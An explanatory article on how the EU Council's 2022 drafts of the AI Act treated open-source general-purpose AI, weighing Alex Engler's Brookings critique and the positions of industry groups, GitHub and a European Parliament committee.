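# Early critiques of regulating open-source general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

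## The Council's 2022 drafts on general-purpose AI and open source

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 with a partial exemption for open-source releases. In between, member state governments rewrote the proposal several times. In 2022 they added rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many different tasks, and worded them to cover open-source systems too. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2022 that covering open-source systems would be counterproductive. Open-source developers, industry groups and civil society organisations also took positions. The dispute was about details of wording, which kept changing during the debate.

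### How the EU makes law, and what the 2021 proposal regulated

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposals for most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, then amend the proposal separately, and it becomes law once both accept the same text. The Council's presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months, writes compromise texts. Officials from the other governments comment on these in a working party, and ministers eventually agree a "general approach", the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament. Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and Czechia in the second. Most of the papers they issued on the Act have the same title, so readers need the dates to tell them apart.

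In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a progress report of 16 May, France wrote that the Commission wanted safe AI systems that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, and a single market for trustworthy applications. The Commission chose to pursue these aims by regulating uses of AI. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to require openness about some others, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine. The heaviest rules would fall on "high-risk" uses, which were AI in products that already need outside safety certification under EU law and a list of sensitive uses in an annex, such as screening job applicants.

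The scheme depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program for ranking CVs was high-risk because its provider offered it for that use.

General-purpose models fit this badly. A model is a mathematical construct with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets from data. A model trained on a broad enough collection of text can translate, answer questions and summarise, and its developer may have no particular customer in mind. Other companies adapt such a pre-trained model to a narrower job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2022, some developers kept the model on their own servers and let customers send inputs to it through an interface called an API. Others published the model's files, so that anyone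 could download it, run it on their own machines and change it.

People call the second route open source, though they disagree about how much a developer must publish to qualify. EleutherAI, a research group that releases models this way, includes software, datasets and models among the things to share. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating text from December 2023, tied an exemption for models to publication of the weights, the architecture and information on usage, but did not list training data. The Council's 2022 drafts used the phrase "open source software" without this detail, and even the last draft did not define it.

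If a developer publishes a language model and a recruitment company downloads it and fine-tunes it to rank applicants, the ranking tool is clearly high-risk. The developer's obligations are less clear, and the Council presidencies disagreed about them.

### Slovenia's Article 52a

Slovenia added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. Under its first paragraph, supplying or using such a system did not "by themselves only" bring it under the Act. Under the second, anyone who put the system on the market in their own name for a regulated purpose, or used it for one, became the provider, with a provider's full duties. The third applied the same rule to anyone who built the system into a product with a regulated purpose, even without changing it. The fourth applied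 these rules whether or not the system was open source.

The reasoning appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. Under the recital, which the digital-policy group Open Future reproduced in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". On that view, the Commission's scheme needed no repair, because the recruitment company gives the system its purpose and so takes on the duties.

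The high-risk rules would have required the recruitment company to provide evidence about training data and testing. The developer would have held most of that evidence, and Article 52a gave the company no right to ask for it. The article also treated open and closed developers alike, exempting a large firm that sold access through an API as fully as a volunteer who posted weights online.

### The French text of May 2022

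By contrast, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which France circulated on 13 May 2022, replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. France wanted to split responsibilities more fairly between those who build general-purpose systems and those who turn them into high-risk products.

Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions or translating. Such a system could be used "in a plurality of contexts" and inside many other systems. The definition set no threshold of size, cost or ability, so it covered a modest speech-recognition model as well as the largest language model. It applied however the system was released, "including as open source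 software". Slovenia had used much the same wording to make clear that an exemption applied regardless of licensing. France kept the wording but replaced the exemption with duties, which therefore applied to open-source releases too.

Under Article 4a, general-purpose AI systems had to meet only the requirements of Article 4b, along with the Act's bans and transparency rules. The Article 4b requirements applied even when the provider supplied only a pre-trained model for the user to fine-tune. A developer therefore could not avoid them by arguing that its model was unfinished, even though that fairly describes many open releases.

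Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Few language models fail that test, since someone could set almost any of them to ranking applicants. For these systems France made a selection of the high-risk requirements apply directly. The final Council text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 25 November, has the articles in their most developed form. In plain words they ask for this:

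- Article 9: manage risk. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them, tests the system, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: look after the data. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias and for gaps.
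- Article 11: write technical documentation before release, keep it current, and make it detailed enough for an authority to check compliance.
- Article 13, in part: supply a manual. It names the provider and explains what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is, which changes the provider has planned, how people can oversee it, and what hardware and upkeep it needs.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and make the system robust against errors and against attacks such as poisoned training data.

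France left out automatic logging (Article 12), design for human oversight (Article 14), and the formal quality management system that makers of high-risk products need. A second list of formalities required the provider to assess its own compliance, without an outside auditor, then register the system, affix the CE mark, give a contact address, and monitor how the system performed after release. A provider outside the EU had to appoint a representative inside it. All providers had to keep the documentation for ten years and give downstream providers the information they needed, with protection for trade secrets.

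Article 4b(6) had a greater effect than either list because it required providers of general-purpose systems to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as "possible use" as a high-risk system. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool assesses the risks of ranking CVs, but the developer of the underlying model would have had to consider hiring, credit, border control and any other use on the high-risk list that someone might try. Engler objected to placing this burden on developers who give their models away.

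Article 4c exempted providers from all of Article 4b if they had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions or other accompanying information. In principle, an open-source developer could have met this condition with one line in the file accompanying the model. But providers had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The wording would have allowed a strict authority to decide that anyone who releases a capable model publicly always has such reasons, or a lenient one to ask for evidence about the particular model.

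Providers also had a continuing duty to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse if they learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse". An open-source developer cannot cut off access the way a company can with an API customer, because the developer cannot take back weights that others have already copied.

Article 55a(3) contained a simpler exemption, which freed micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from all of Article 4b. Under the EU's standard definition, these have fewer than 250 staff and either at most €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. On paper, this exempted many open-source start-ups, whatever they wrote in their instructions. But the exemption did not depend on openness, so a large company that published a model for free did not benefit, and it is unclear whether a loose group of volunteers would have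 counted as an enterprise.

### The Czech revisions and the general approach

Czechia took over the Council presidency in July with other priorities. The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), which Czechia had prepared in June, put four open issues to governments: the definition of AI, the high-risk list, enforcement and national security. General-purpose AI was not one of them. The text that Czechia presented on 20 July left the French scheme almost intact. The requirements still applied directly, and the manual lost only its account of human oversight measures. A copy with Italy's remarks in the margin survives as the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Italy asked for changes on logging and on insurers but left the rows for Articles 4a to 4c empty. One government's silence proves little.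 The text's date is more important, because this was the current draft when Engler published in August.

Czechia made a large change in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 23 September. It replaced direct application of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems with implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts later under powers the law gives it. The Commission would have had to adopt these acts within 18 months of the AI Act's entry into force, after a detailed impact assessment, and the requirements would not have bound general-purpose systems until then.

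The Czech draft delayed the requirements but also broadened them. France had selected articles from the high-risk chapter, while Czechia referred to the whole chapter, including logging and human oversight, and left the Commission to "specify and adapt" it in light of technical feasibility and the market. Developers therefore faced a longer list of requirements and could not yet tell how demanding they would be. The Commission could have used this power to set lighter requirements for open releases, but the article did not oblige it to consider them. National governments also kept some control over the process. According to the note accompanying the final text, they would have the final say on how the requirements applied.

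Czechia also revised the exemption in Article 4c. A provider now had to exclude "all" high-risk uses, whereas the French draft had said "any", which could have been read as "at least one". Czechia deleted the phrase about statistically significant trends, so a single reported case of misuse could trigger the provider's duty to act. The response could be modest, however, because the provider only had to take "necessary and proportionate" measures, taking into account the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks. This was probably a gain for open-source developers, since a public warning could be a proportionate response when nobody can retrieve the model. Small firms lost their exemption if they had partner or linked enterprises, because Czechia wanted to stop larger companies from using them to avoid the rules.

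The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 19 October made smaller changes. Czechia told the Commission to also consider the specific features of the AI value chain. The draft let general-purpose AI providers join codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments under official supervision. It also made breaches of these providers' duties punishable by fines, which the September text had left out.

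On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the final version to ministers, who adopted it as the general approach on 6 December, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). By then Czechia had postponed most of the formalities, such as registration and CE marking, until the implementing acts applied, but not the duty to inform downstream providers.

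Through all these rounds, the governments kept the phrase "including as open source software", although the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had by then proposed alternative wording. They did change France's "modality in which" to "how".

| | Slovenian text, November 2021 | French text, May 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of the general-purpose developer | None for offering the system | Selected high-risk requirements, if the system may serve a high-risk use | The whole high-risk chapter, as the Commission adapts it |
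| Start of those requirements | Never | With the Act itself | With implementing acts, due within 18 months of entry into force |
| Open-source systems | Same exemption as the rest | Same duties as the rest | Same duties as the rest |
| Way out | Not needed | Exclude "any" high-risk uses, in good faith | Exclude "all" high-risk uses, in good faith |
| Response to misuse | No duty | All necessary measures against statistically significant trends | Necessary and proportionate measures against known misuse |
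| Small and medium-sized firms | No special rule needed | Exempt | Exempt, unless they have partner or linked enterprises |
| Company that makes a high-risk product from the system | Becomes the provider | Owes the high-risk duties, with the developer's cooperation | Becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, with the developer's cooperation |

### Who would have counted as a provider

Whether these articles covered a given open release depended on how the general approach defined "provider" and "making available". A provider is any person, company, public authority or "other body" that builds or commissions an AI system and then, in its own name or under its own trademark, places it on the market or puts it into service, even if it charges nothing. Placing on the market means the first "making available" of the system in the EU. Under Article 3(10), a developer makes a system available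 by supplying it for others to distribute or use in the EU, with or without a fee, as long as this happens "in the course of a commercial activity".

Releasing a model for free therefore did not exempt anyone. The word "commercial" could have exempted some developers, but the Council's list of definitions does not explain it. A company that publishes a model to win customers for its cloud service acts commercially on any sensible reading. Volunteers who post weights and earn nothing can reasonably claim that they do not. A non-profit institute with corporate sponsors is a harder case, as is a start-up that hopes to sell support later. The mention of open source in Article 3(1b) does not settle these cases, because it confirms only that an open release can count as placing on the market, not that every open release does.

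A developer could also become a provider by "putting into service" a system, which means supplying it directly to a user for first use or starting to use it themselves. That definition has no commercial condition, but it refers to the system's intended purpose, so it applies awkwardly to a general-purpose model that anyone may download.

The general approach kept two exclusions for research that Slovenia had introduced. Article 2(6) excluded systems specifically built and "put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(7) excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems". In its June options paper for the Council of the EU, Czechia had similarly written, while discussing national security, that the "development phase is anyway out of scope."

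These exclusions covered research but gave little protection to publishing a model. Under recital 12b, obligations began once the research led to a system within the Act's scope being placed on the market. A university could have trained a general-purpose model without any obligations. If it then published the model under a licence that permits every use, it could hardly have claimed that research was the sole purpose. It would have had to argue that the release was not "commercial" or rely on an exclusion under Article 4c. Article 2(8), the exemption for private individuals, would not have helped a hobbyist who released a model, because it covered only people who use AI systems.

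The drafts make it fairly clear who would have had duties, but not how authorities would have enforced them. A large company that released a capable model under an open licence, as part of its business and without ruling out high-risk uses, was a provider under the French text and the Czech ones. The Commission never wrote the implementing acts, because the law as adopted took another route, and no authority had to decide what good faith meant or which measures against misuse were proportionate. The hardest case would have been a recall, which authorities could order for systems that broke the rules. The Council of the EU defined a recall as any measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A developer could do this for a model behind an API by switching off a server, but it is hard to see how one could have complied when the weights were on thousands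 of private machines.

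## Alex Engler's argument for leaving open-source releases out

Engler made his case on 24 August 2022 in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He accepted much of the Council's reasoning. General-purpose models were improving quickly and turning up in new products, their behaviour was hard to explain, and companies that offered them only through an API left customers unable to examine what they were building on. He objected to extending the new duties to developers who give their models away. He did not number his points, but the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

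1. The Council's draft would make developers legally liable for releasing an open-source general-purpose model.
2. Fear of liability would lead developers to release fewer models.
3. Open models spread power over AI beyond a few large technology companies, and they let outside researchers study how such models behave.
4. Anyone who uses a model in hiring, in a dangerous product or in another application that the Act covers would face its rules anyway, whether the model is open or closed.
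5. The rule would therefore cost a great deal and do little to make general-purpose AI safer.

Engler wanted the Council to return to its earlier approach, under which an open-source model stayed exempt until someone used it for a high-risk purpose. In a Twitter exchange reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site, he said he wanted to exempt the act of open-sourcing but regulate open-source models in use like any others. Under his proposal, a company that ranked job applicants with a free model would have had the same duties as one that paid for its model.

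### Duties on release

France had written open-source software into the definition of general-purpose AI, so Engler was right that an open release could bring duties. The duties applied only to models with a plausible high-risk use. Engler and Renda (2022) thought it highly unlikely that any general-purpose model lacked one, in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. CEPS, the Brussels think tank where Andrea Renda worked, published the paper on 30 September with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

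In August, Engler discussed two exemptions and found both inadequate. One covered AI used only for research and development, but he noted that open-source developers mostly want to build things that people use. The other required developers to exclude high-risk uses. He said developers could qualify only by banning misuse and also preventing it, which he called impossible once a model is released. That slightly overstates the condition. Under Article 4c of the Council of the EU's July draft, a provider had to respond to misuse that it detected or heard about, but did not have to look for it. Its response had to include "all necessary measures" against further misuse, though, and Engler was right that a developer cannot prevent misuse of a model that others have downloaded.

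Engler did not mention the exemption for small and medium-sized enterprises, which had been in the text since May and was probably the most useful one for small developers. Five weeks later, he and Renda described it, including its thresholds. They still recommended exempting open-source releases outright, partly because developers might not know whether their models and licences qualified for the available exemptions.

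Engler also did not discuss the condition that a provider supply the system "in the course of a commercial activity". The Council had not explained the phrase, but together with the enterprise exemption it seems to excuse small developers from the duties whether or not they do business. EU law counts any entity engaged in an economic activity as an enterprise, whatever its legal form. A small group that releases a model as part of a business is therefore probably an exempt enterprise, while one that does no business is probably not supplying the model commercially. An authority could have read "commercial" more broadly than "economic", which could have left some small groups subject to the duties. Still, they would probably have fallen mainly on larger organisations, such as Google, whose BERT language model Engler gave as an example of an open release.

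### Regulatory duties and lawsuits

Engler used "liability" for both the Act's duties and private lawsuits, which work differently. An authority can enforce a regulatory duty, such as keeping technical documentation, even if the model has harmed no one. In a civil lawsuit, someone who has suffered a loss asks a court to make the developer pay. In Engler's hypothetical example, a product built on an open model is involved in a disaster, and the company responsible sues the model's developers to shift the blame.

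A company could have tried to sue the developers without any AI Act. Berezovskyi (2022), replying to Engler's argument on a mailing list about web standards, noted that open-source developers disclaim liability in their licences. He added that nobody claims safety rules expose the developers of GCC, a free tool for turning source code into programs, to lawsuits when a bug in it makes a safety-critical system fail. Berezovskyi said he was not a lawyer, and he had searched the Commission's 2021 proposal for mentions of open source, whereas Engler was criticising the Council's draft. His point about licences still holds. The company in Engler's scenario took the model under such a licence, so the disclaimer would be an obstacle to its claim, though national laws limit how much liability anyone can disclaim. An injured member of the public, who has agreed to no licence, would not face that obstacle.

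The Act's duties could still have helped a claimant who had to prove fault in court, because the claimant could point to a duty the developer had neglected. Existing rights to compensation for defective products would have continued alongside those duties, as Czechia made explicit in a recital to the Council of the EU's September draft.

On 28 September, after Engler had published his post, the Commission proposed two directives on civil liability. One, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), concerned defective products, for which manufacturers are liable even without proof of fault. It would bring software under these rules but exempt open-source software that is not developed or supplied commercially. *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper by the code-hosting company GitHub, reproduces the recital on this exemption. Under the recital, software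 was commercial if it was supplied for a price, or if the supplier used personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

That same month the Commission described commercial activity more broadly in its proposal for a Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The possible signs of such activity there also included charging for technical support and running a platform through which the developer earns money from other services. A start-up that gave away a model and sold support for it might therefore have been commercial under one proposal and not under the other. Taylor Wessing's *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, also treats the boundary of commercial activity as uncertain. The exclusion survived later revisions, according to *Liability for defective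 products*, a page on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The page lists the harms that give a right to compensation, such as death, injury and damage to property. A company seeking to recover its business losses from a developer, as in Engler's scenario, would have needed another legal basis.

The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims that do require proof of fault. A victim may be unable to show how someone's negligence led an opaque system to cause harm, so the Commission would have let courts presume the causal link. Bradley-Schmieg (2022), writing on a public-policy mailing list, understood the directive to cover only high-risk AI. However, GitHub quotes a recital in which the Commission also allowed the presumption for other AI systems where proof would be excessively difficult. GitHub cites exclusions for open source in the product liability and Cyber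 Resilience proposals but none in this one. A volunteer developer therefore had little to fear from product liability but somewhat more from a negligence claim.

### BLOOM under the July draft

Engler considered BLOOM the most promising open model. More than 900 researchers had recently built this language model, which handles 46 human languages, in a collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face. They trained it on a French government supercomputer, which Engler thought left it "more exposed to the new regulations". He did not go through the Act's articles to show which obligations would have applied to it.

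BLOOM was almost certainly a general-purpose AI system, because it produces text in dozens of languages for whatever purpose a user has. A recruitment company could have adapted it to rank applicants, so it also met the high-risk condition.

It is less clear who the provider was. The individual researchers probably do not qualify, because they did not each release BLOOM in their own name. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate if organising the project amounts to developing the model or having it developed. The collaboration might have counted as an "other body", but an authority would then have needed to find someone to hold responsible for it. Lending a supercomputer does not make the French state a provider. It also does not affect whether the Act applies, because Article 2 of the Council of the EU's July draft covered anyone who placed a system on the EU market, wherever they were established.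 Engler's remark about exposure makes more sense as a point about enforcement, since French authorities can act against a project in France more easily than one abroad.

Whether anyone placed BLOOM on the market depends on who its provider was. If the provider was Hugging Face, and it earned money from services around the models it hosted, the release looks commercial, at least by the test in the Cyber Resilience proposal. If the provider was a research collaboration with nothing to sell, it could have argued that the release was not commercial. The research exclusion would have been a weak defence for either provider, because the public could download BLOOM for purposes other than research.

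If the release was commercial, Hugging Face would still have had no obligations under Article 4b if it fell below the EU's limits on staff and finances for the enterprise exemption. From September, it would also have needed to have no partner or linked enterprises, which can depend on who owns its shares. The collaboration would first have had to show that it was an enterprise, which is hard to reconcile with claiming to have no commercial activity.

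A provider that was too large could still have relied on Article 4c. It could have excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information instead of the licence. If BLOOM's documents ruled out only some of the uses on the high-risk list, they might have satisfied the July wording ("any") but not the September wording ("all"). Even if they ruled out every use on the list, an authority could have asked whether the developers had reason to expect misuse.

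BLOOM might therefore have escaped the draft's requirements at any of three points, so Engler's example does not establish that the draft would have burdened it. But its developers could not have been sure of escaping, and that uncertainty supports his second premise better than his first.

### Whether developers would have held back

Engler's second premise, that liability would deter open-source releases, is a forecast. He explained why it would but named no developer who had withheld a model because of the draft. He wrote that regulators in different member states might interpret the Act differently, and a developer would have to worry about all of them. He told VentureBeat that most open-source developers do not aim to sell their software and already struggle to build models that come close to those of large firms. The mechanism is plausible, since people who earn nothing from a release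 have little reason to accept even a small legal risk, but the number of releases it would have prevented is unknown.

Engler weakened his own case in the same interview by saying that developers could release a model outside the EU and the requirements would then have "a very minimal impact". If so, the rules would have deterred fewer releases than his post suggests, though they would also have protected people less. His remark is legally doubtful, since the draft covered foreign providers and people in the EU can download a model from a foreign website. But he may have been right in practice, because a European authority would have had trouble enforcing documentation duties against volunteers on another continent.

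### What open models are worth

Engler argued that open models were valuable partly because few institutions could afford to train a leading general-purpose model, which could cost many millions of dollars. He expected large companies to publish fewer models as the technology became more profitable, and there were few non-profit alternatives. The Allen Institute for AI had released the language model ELMo but had recently said it might move away from such work, so his main examples were EleutherAI and the BLOOM collaboration.

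Engler's evidence on research is stronger. Researchers had used open models to find biased associations with particular words, show how someone might deliberately manipulate a model, compare how reliably models write code, and measure the carbon emissions from AI development. Much of this work requires access to the model itself. His example of content creators who showed that YouTube was unfairly withholding advertising income from LGBTQ videos is less relevant, because they tested a company's system from outside. Engler claimed only that a general understanding of how models work can help with such audits.

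Alek Tarkowski (2022), director of strategy at Open Future, accepted that Engler had made a good argument for the value of open-source models. But he objected that Engler had not explained why they should go unregulated, beyond a general claim that regulation stifles innovation. He asked which features of open-source development solve the problems that the Council was trying to regulate. In the version of his message that Bradley-Schmieg quoted, he also asked whether an exemption would resemble earlier ones, such as those for openly licensed content in copyright law, and suspected that it would not. The objection is a good one, since plenty of valuable things are regulated, and it came from someone who works for openness.

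Engler's partial answer was that a company that downloads a model can examine it, retrain it and look for weaknesses far more freely than an API customer can. Engler and Renda concluded that whoever turns an open model into a high-risk system should bear full responsibility for it. Access to the model replaces some of the documentation the Council wanted from developers, but not a record of the training data, which nobody can recover in full from the weights.

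Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised this problem in the Twitter exchange, though she said she had not studied the Act and was not a lawyer. She argued that if part of the purpose is to require documentation, only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. Engler's general reply, which does not answer the point about documentation, was that requirements at the point of release would leave fewer open alternatives because they would not stop companies from selling models through APIs. Engler and Renda acknowledged that documentation of training data would be very valuable to later developers, but they would have left it voluntary for open releases.

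Bender suggested banning commercial products built on poorly documented models. Engler's approach would have had a similar effect for high-risk uses. A company that could not show how an open model's developers had chosen and checked their data would have struggled to meet the Act's requirements, so it would have had a reason to pick a better documented model. For all other uses, the developer could have released the model without documentation.

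### Misuse by private individuals

Bender's other objection is to the fourth premise, that the Act would have regulated all harmful uses anyway. She asked what would happen when Hugging Face or a similar site hosts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, or GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from the forum 4chan, and private individuals download copies to flood online spaces with toxic content. The Act would not have covered most of these individuals as users, because the Council of the EU's July draft excluded anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a "user".

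Engler replied that duties on developers would not have stopped malicious uses either. He told VentureBeat that a well-built model that meets every requirement can still serve a malicious user, and that people have long been able to create fake accounts with ordinary browser-automation software. He would have judged a law differently, and might have accepted it, if it were meant to slow the spread of large models because they are dangerous, but the Act was not such a law. His reply supports a narrower version of the premise, that the Council's rule adds little protection against harms the Act does not address.

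Even that version is a little too strong, because developers can remove harmful material before training. In Brookings' *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, Engler later called this an "impactful" way to influence a model, citing OpenAI's removal of violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. A determined user can undo some of this by retraining an open model on other data, but a casual user may not bother.

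### Engler's later writing

Engler still wanted open-source releases left out, but he came to ask more of companies that sell access to their models. In September, Engler and Renda proposed "soft commitments" for these companies, such as stating which uses they considered safe and joining a voluntary code of conduct. They wanted a full exemption for placing a model online, provided that anyone could download the entire model under an open licence. Elsewhere in the paper, they added that the company deploying a model might not be able to carry the whole responsibility if the model is not entirely open or easy to adapt, for instance because it needs massive hardware. They suggested that smaller firms could in some cases rely on outside audits of large open-source systems. BLOOM, with its supercomputer, may be such a case. They did not say how this reservation fitted with their proposal to exempt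 open-source models from all the Act's requirements.

By November, Engler (2022) was arguing for a binding rule in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. Developers who market a model for high-risk uses would have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test it thoroughly and take full responsibility for the finished system. Engler also conceded much of Bender's point about downloads. He called deepfakes, harassment and disinformation made with freely available models "proliferation harms", and admitted that his plan would probably make them slightly worse. He thought that content moderation and laws on online platforms were better ways to deal with them.

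In early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Engler described information sharing and risk management as reasonable requirements for commercial developers of the largest models. Both resemble duties that the Council had proposed in 2022. In a footnote to the Brookings commentary, he explained that the requirements should apply only to commercial developers and not to open-sourcing a model.

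## What developers, industry and civil society asked for

Between September 2022 and January 2023, trade associations, a code-hosting company and several non-profits told EU lawmakers how they wanted the Act to treat general-purpose AI. Their papers are good evidence of what each organisation wanted and which wording in the drafts worried it, but weak evidence of how the rules would have worked in practice, because no developer had yet had to follow them.

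### Leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act

On 27 September, ten industry associations asked the EU to drop the general-purpose rules. BSA (2022), a trade association for companies that sell software to businesses, led the statement. The associations wanted to keep the Commission's original approach, in which the heavy duties depend on how someone uses AI. They predicted that the new rules would put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", slow AI adoption in Europe and severely affect open-source development. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

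The associations' main example, reported by the technology news site Tech Monitor, was a tool that extracts information from documents as different as university transcripts and government forms, and that others adapt to their needs. Its developer would have had to assess the risks in many sectors in advance and then keep monitoring the tool. That monitoring could conflict with data protection law if the documents contained personal data. The complaint about assessing risks in advance is fair, because France had told developers to consider every possible high-risk use, but it applies equally to open and closed tools.

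The associations made a broader argument about open source, which Open Future quoted in *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). They wrote that open-source developers would have to comply "at all phases of development, regardless of market placement and risk definition", and that everyone who worked on code that might eventually lead to a general-purpose system would be responsible.

The claim about market placement is wrong. In the Council of the EU's French text, systems had to meet the requirements "before their placing on the Union market or putting into service", so a developer who never released or used a system had no obligations. The Czech draft of 23 September, dated four days before the statement, also contained the general exclusion for research. A recital in the Council's general approach placed even a company's research on its own products outside the Act.

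The associations had a better case on the phases of development. Developers' duties depended on a release, but a developer who planned one had to work on compliance earlier, because training data is hard to check properly after training. Risk management also had to continue throughout a system's life cycle, which the general approach defined as starting with design. A 2023 paper in the Council of the EU's files likewise described the Council's rules as covering these systems "from their conception phase to their use".

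The associations were also partly right about risk, because the rules covered any model that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. They were wrong about contributors, because a programmer who only fixed a bug in a shared library was not releasing a system in their own name and so was not a provider.

The statement was also partly out of date when it appeared. It criticised the French proposal, but a Czech draft had already replaced that proposal's directly applicable requirements with implementing acts. National officials discussed the Czech draft on 22 September and again on 29 September, two days after the statement.

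Adam Leon Smith of Dragonfly, whom Tech Monitor described as a UK industry representative to the EU's AI standards group, disagreed with the associations. He said general-purpose components could cause the harm the Act was meant to prevent, and that the risk was arguably greater when developers had not foreseen a use. He added that open-source developers could escape the duties by putting "an extra line or two" about permitted uses in their documentation. Engler had called this exemption practically impossible to obtain, reading its conditions as strictly as possible. Leon Smith did not mention those conditions, which included good faith and a duty to act on known misuse.

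BSA represents companies that it calls leaders in AI and cloud computing. Harm to open source was one of four arguments for the exemption it requested, which went far beyond open source. The exemption would have freed both volunteer developers and companies selling access to a model through an API from these duties. The companies' customers would have carried the duties for any high-risk product they built.

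### Exempting open source until someone deploys or sells it

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had already drafted a narrower exemption. It approved its opinion by 17 votes to one on 5 September, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was responsible for the text. The committee was advising the two committees that led the Parliament's work on the Act.

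Article 2(4a) of the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would have exempted open-source AI systems from the Act until someone put them into service or supplied them for payment, whether the payment was for the system itself, access to it as a service or technical support. A research group could therefore have published a model without taking on duties under the Act, but a company that used the model to rank job applicants would have taken on the duties of a provider.

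The committee based its argument on ordinary open-source software, whose licences let anyone run, study, change and share a program. Under these licences the user bears the liability by default, although a company that sells the program as a service may keep that liability. The committee wanted developers of open-source AI to be able to work in the same way. It cited Commission research that open-source software adds €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's economy, but lawmakers can learn little about AI models in particular from that figure.

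A payment test is easier to apply than the Council's "commercial activity" test, but it is more lenient toward large companies. A company that gave a model away to attract customers to its other products was probably acting commercially under the Council's text. The committee's text would have exempted the company until it charged for the model or related services, or until somebody put the model into service.

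The committee's Article 23a made the exemption less secure. When a company adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose, that company became a provider, but the original developer still had to manage risks, check its data, write documentation and take measures against foreseeable misuse. The article made no exception to these duties for open source, even though the committee had copied France's definition of general-purpose AI, including the words about open-source software. An authority could have concluded that the exemption ended for everyone once the adapted model was in use. A recital supported the opposite reading, because it transferred the provider's obligations to whoever put the system into service. The original developer was safer if another company only sold the model or support for it, because Article 23a then made the seller the provider and the developer only had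 to supply information on request.

In its position paper of 20 October, GitHub found parts of this text "encouraging" and proposed changes to it. It also wanted the Council to recognise that a model file differs from a working AI system. Getting an answer from a file of weights requires software that loads the file, feeds it an input and returns the output, as well as an interface for typing the question and reading the reply. GitHub described a stack of six software layers, from hardware management to the user interface, with the model as one layer and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX as an example of it.

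GitHub therefore proposed a recital under which code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" would not count as AI systems. A model file can't produce outputs by itself, but a competent user with suitable hardware can turn it into a working system with free tools such as TensorFlow Serving, which GitHub itself gave as an example of the other layers. The recital would have left a downloadable model unregulated even if the same model was regulated when offered through an API. It was not limited to free releases, so companies that sold model files might have benefited too. In another recital, GitHub accepted that commercial suppliers of models should cooperate with the companies that build on them.

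GitHub also asked the Council to delete Article 4a(2), which applied the general-purpose rules to pre-trained models even if the user still had to fine-tune them. It argued that fine-tuning is development, and the draft already excluded research and development. But that argument applies to the company that fine-tunes a model, not to the original developer's release of it. GitHub proposed another amendment to cover release, extending the research exclusion to "the sharing of free and open source software code and AI models". This change would have mattered more than the deletion because it would have exempted publication itself.

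GitHub asked for "including as open source software" to be struck from the definition of general-purpose AI. That change alone would have achieved little, because the definition would still have covered systems "irrespective of how" they reached the market. Open-source developers needed an explicit exemption, and GitHub turned to the committee's opinion for that.

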